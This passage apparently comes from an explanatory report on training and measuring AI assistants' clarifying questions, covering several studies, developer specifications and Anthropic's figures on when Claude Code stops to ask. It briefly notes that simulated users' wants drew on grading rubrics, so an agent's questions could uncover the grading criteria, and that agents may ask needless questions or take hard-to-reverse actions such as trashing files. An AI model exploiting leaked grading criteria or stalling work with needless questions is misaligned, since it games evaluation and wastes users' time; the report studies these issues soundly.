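Another approach is to have models imitate people who ask good questions. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, argue that this approach is limited because a model that learns from transcripts overhears conversations without taking part in them. In their example, Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside, and he replies, "Building what?" Most people who read Alice's remark would expect him to say something like "Awesome!" Bob asked because of something in his own understanding that the transcript does not show.

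To test how predictable clarification questions are, Madureira and Schlangen ran a small pilot with 90 moments from a game in which one player describes a scene and another rebuilds it from clip art. The second player had asked for clarification in half of them. Three other people saw the conversation and scene up to each moment and decided whether they would ask. Depending on the person, they would have asked in 36% to 85% of the moments. The three people's agreement averaged a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance, and fell to 0.06 when the original player counted as a fourth judge.

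Madureira and Schlangen also compare these people with trained models. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted questions that really occurred with the share of real questions that were predicted. People scored 0.51 and the best models 0.41, but the comparison is misleading because half of the pilot's moments contained a question, compared with about 11% of the player's turns in the whole game. Predicting a question every time would score 0.67 in the pilot and about 0.20 in the whole game. The models beat that baseline, so they had learned something from the transcripts, but the people scored below it.

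The pilot is therefore better evidence that people differ widely in when they ask than that models cannot learn anything from the record. It also doesn't explain why models ask too little, since imperfect imitation could just as easily make them ask too much. An assistant needs to ask when the answer would improve the result, whether or not a particular person would have asked, and developers can reward that directly.

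### Rewarding the details that questions recover

In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people answered fewer questions from a trained assistant than from an ordinary one and got better results. To train it, the researchers took an existing set of very detailed descriptions of photographs, treated each description as a complete request for an image, and hid parts of it.

1. A language model splits the description into separate details. It gives each one a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?"
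2. The program hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often. A model rewrites the rest as an ordinary short request.
3. The assistant, which sees only the short request, asks one question for each hidden detail, without knowing how many there are. A simulated user has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a new description of the image, and another model checks which of the hidden details it contains.
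5. The assistant's reward is the share of hidden details it recovered.

With importance weights, that share is

*u* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ χᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where the sums run over the hidden details, *w*ᵢ is a detail's weight, and χᵢ is 1 if the new description contains it and 0 if not. Suppose a request about the drafts hides three details: that the user wants them archived (weight 0.9), that file names must stay the same (0.4) and what to call the archive (0.2). An assistant that recovers the first and third scores 1.1/1.5 = 0.73. In training, Pranav M R and colleagues gave every detail the same weight, which would make it 0.67. The two versions ranked the assistants identically.

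For each request, the assistant makes 32 attempts, and training reinforces those that score above the average. If the assistant can guess a detail from the request alone, nearly every attempt gets it right and the average rises, so guessing it gives an attempt no advantage. An attempt does gain an advantage by asking a question that uncovers something the other attempts missed. The table shows the results on new requests, with a simulated user who answered every question.

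| Hidden details recovered | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training made the assistant much better at asking questions but did not improve its guesses about what users wanted. Its questions recovered information that was missing from the short request, or that this small model, Qwen3-8B, could not extract from it. The assistant had no files or history to consult, so the result cannot show how much of that information more context would have supplied.

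The assistant learned what to ask better than it learned when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with one question per detail. Training with simulated users who might lose patience did not help it deal with such users. In the 456 rounds with real people, the participants, not the assistant, decided when to stop. The study is therefore good evidence that training improves the questions, but it did not test whether the assistant knows when a question is worth asking.

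The results with human participants also suggest that the benefit came from the exchange. The trained assistant had a clear advantage in rounds where participants answered three to five questions, but no significant advantage where they answered none or one. Its questions were less often answerable with yes or no, whereas people in conversation do well by briefly offering a candidate reading for the other person to confirm. This difference makes sense because the assistant had nothing to base a candidate reading on.

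The method starts from a complete request, so it can hide only information that somebody has written down. It could teach an assistant to ask whether anyone still needs an old draft only if some of the training requests involved promises of that kind.

### Long research tasks and lists of readings

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained research agents to ask questions, because an agent may spend half an hour reading before the user sees that it misunderstood the topic. The training data expanded 50 sample tasks into 2,347 turns of simulated conversation. The reward measures how close a question comes to something the user wants but has not said. It also includes a bonus for asking only one thing at a time and penalties for repetition and irrelevance.

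The trained agent uncovered more of what the simulated users wanted than the clarification steps built into commercial research products did. The benefit of its questions also grew when a more capable agent did the research afterwards, which is evidence against the idea that stronger models will make questions pointless. However, unlike real users, the simulated users had unstated wants drawn partly from the rubrics used to grade the reports, so a good question could reveal some of the grading criteria.

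An assistant can answer each plausible reading of a request separately instead of asking which one the user meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The paper's model outputs both readings, with a database query for each.

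For an ambiguous request, the model's reward during training is the share of valid answers that it includes, so giving one of two valid answers earns 0.5. For a clear request, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so giving the right answer plus one needless alternative also earns 0.5. This teaches the model to cover several meanings when a request has them, without inventing extra ones.

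The trained four-billion-parameter model found every valid reading of 74% of ambiguous database requests. A model almost 60 times its size did so for 18% when it was only instructed to look for ambiguity. On questions about short passages, the trained model was less selective, and only 41% of the answers it listed for clear questions were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety matters. As with the list of Santas, this is true only if the user can easily ignore the extra readings.

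### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) advised the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The advice to state assumptions and ask was a guideline in the February 2025 version, meaning that context could override it, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi.

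OpenAI has since rewritten the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement of 29 October 2026, which organises the guidance around five values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". The new version revises what the model should do about side effects and adds guidance on context, memory and personalisation, which matters more as assistants store more about their users. The announcement does not list clarifying questions among the changes.

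According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same. None of this advice specifies how sure a model should be before it proceeds without asking. "As appropriate" leaves that to the model's judgment, and training on ratings of single replies could lead it to set the threshold too low.

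### How often a coding agent stops to ask

The best published figures on deployed agents come from the same Anthropic study, which covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

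Many of these stops had little to do with what the user meant, so the 16.4% isn't directly comparable to the 2% in the chat logs.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

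If these shares also hold for the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns (0.13 × 16.4%). The figure is about 8% if we include turns where it offered a choice between approaches. Some of those choices were probably about things the user had not yet decided.

Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A planning feature in the product may also affect the rate, and Claude itself classified the conversations. Users' interruptions give some idea of what Claude failed to ask about. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of that information may have been in the files, and Claude might have obtained some of the rest by asking.

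New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from checking every action to watching for trouble as they gain experience. This works only when they can see the trouble, and a failed test is easier to notice than a draft missing from a folder.

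An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would seldom need to interrupt its user. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But that figure probably leaves out actions like moving a file to the trash, which become permanent if nobody notices in time.
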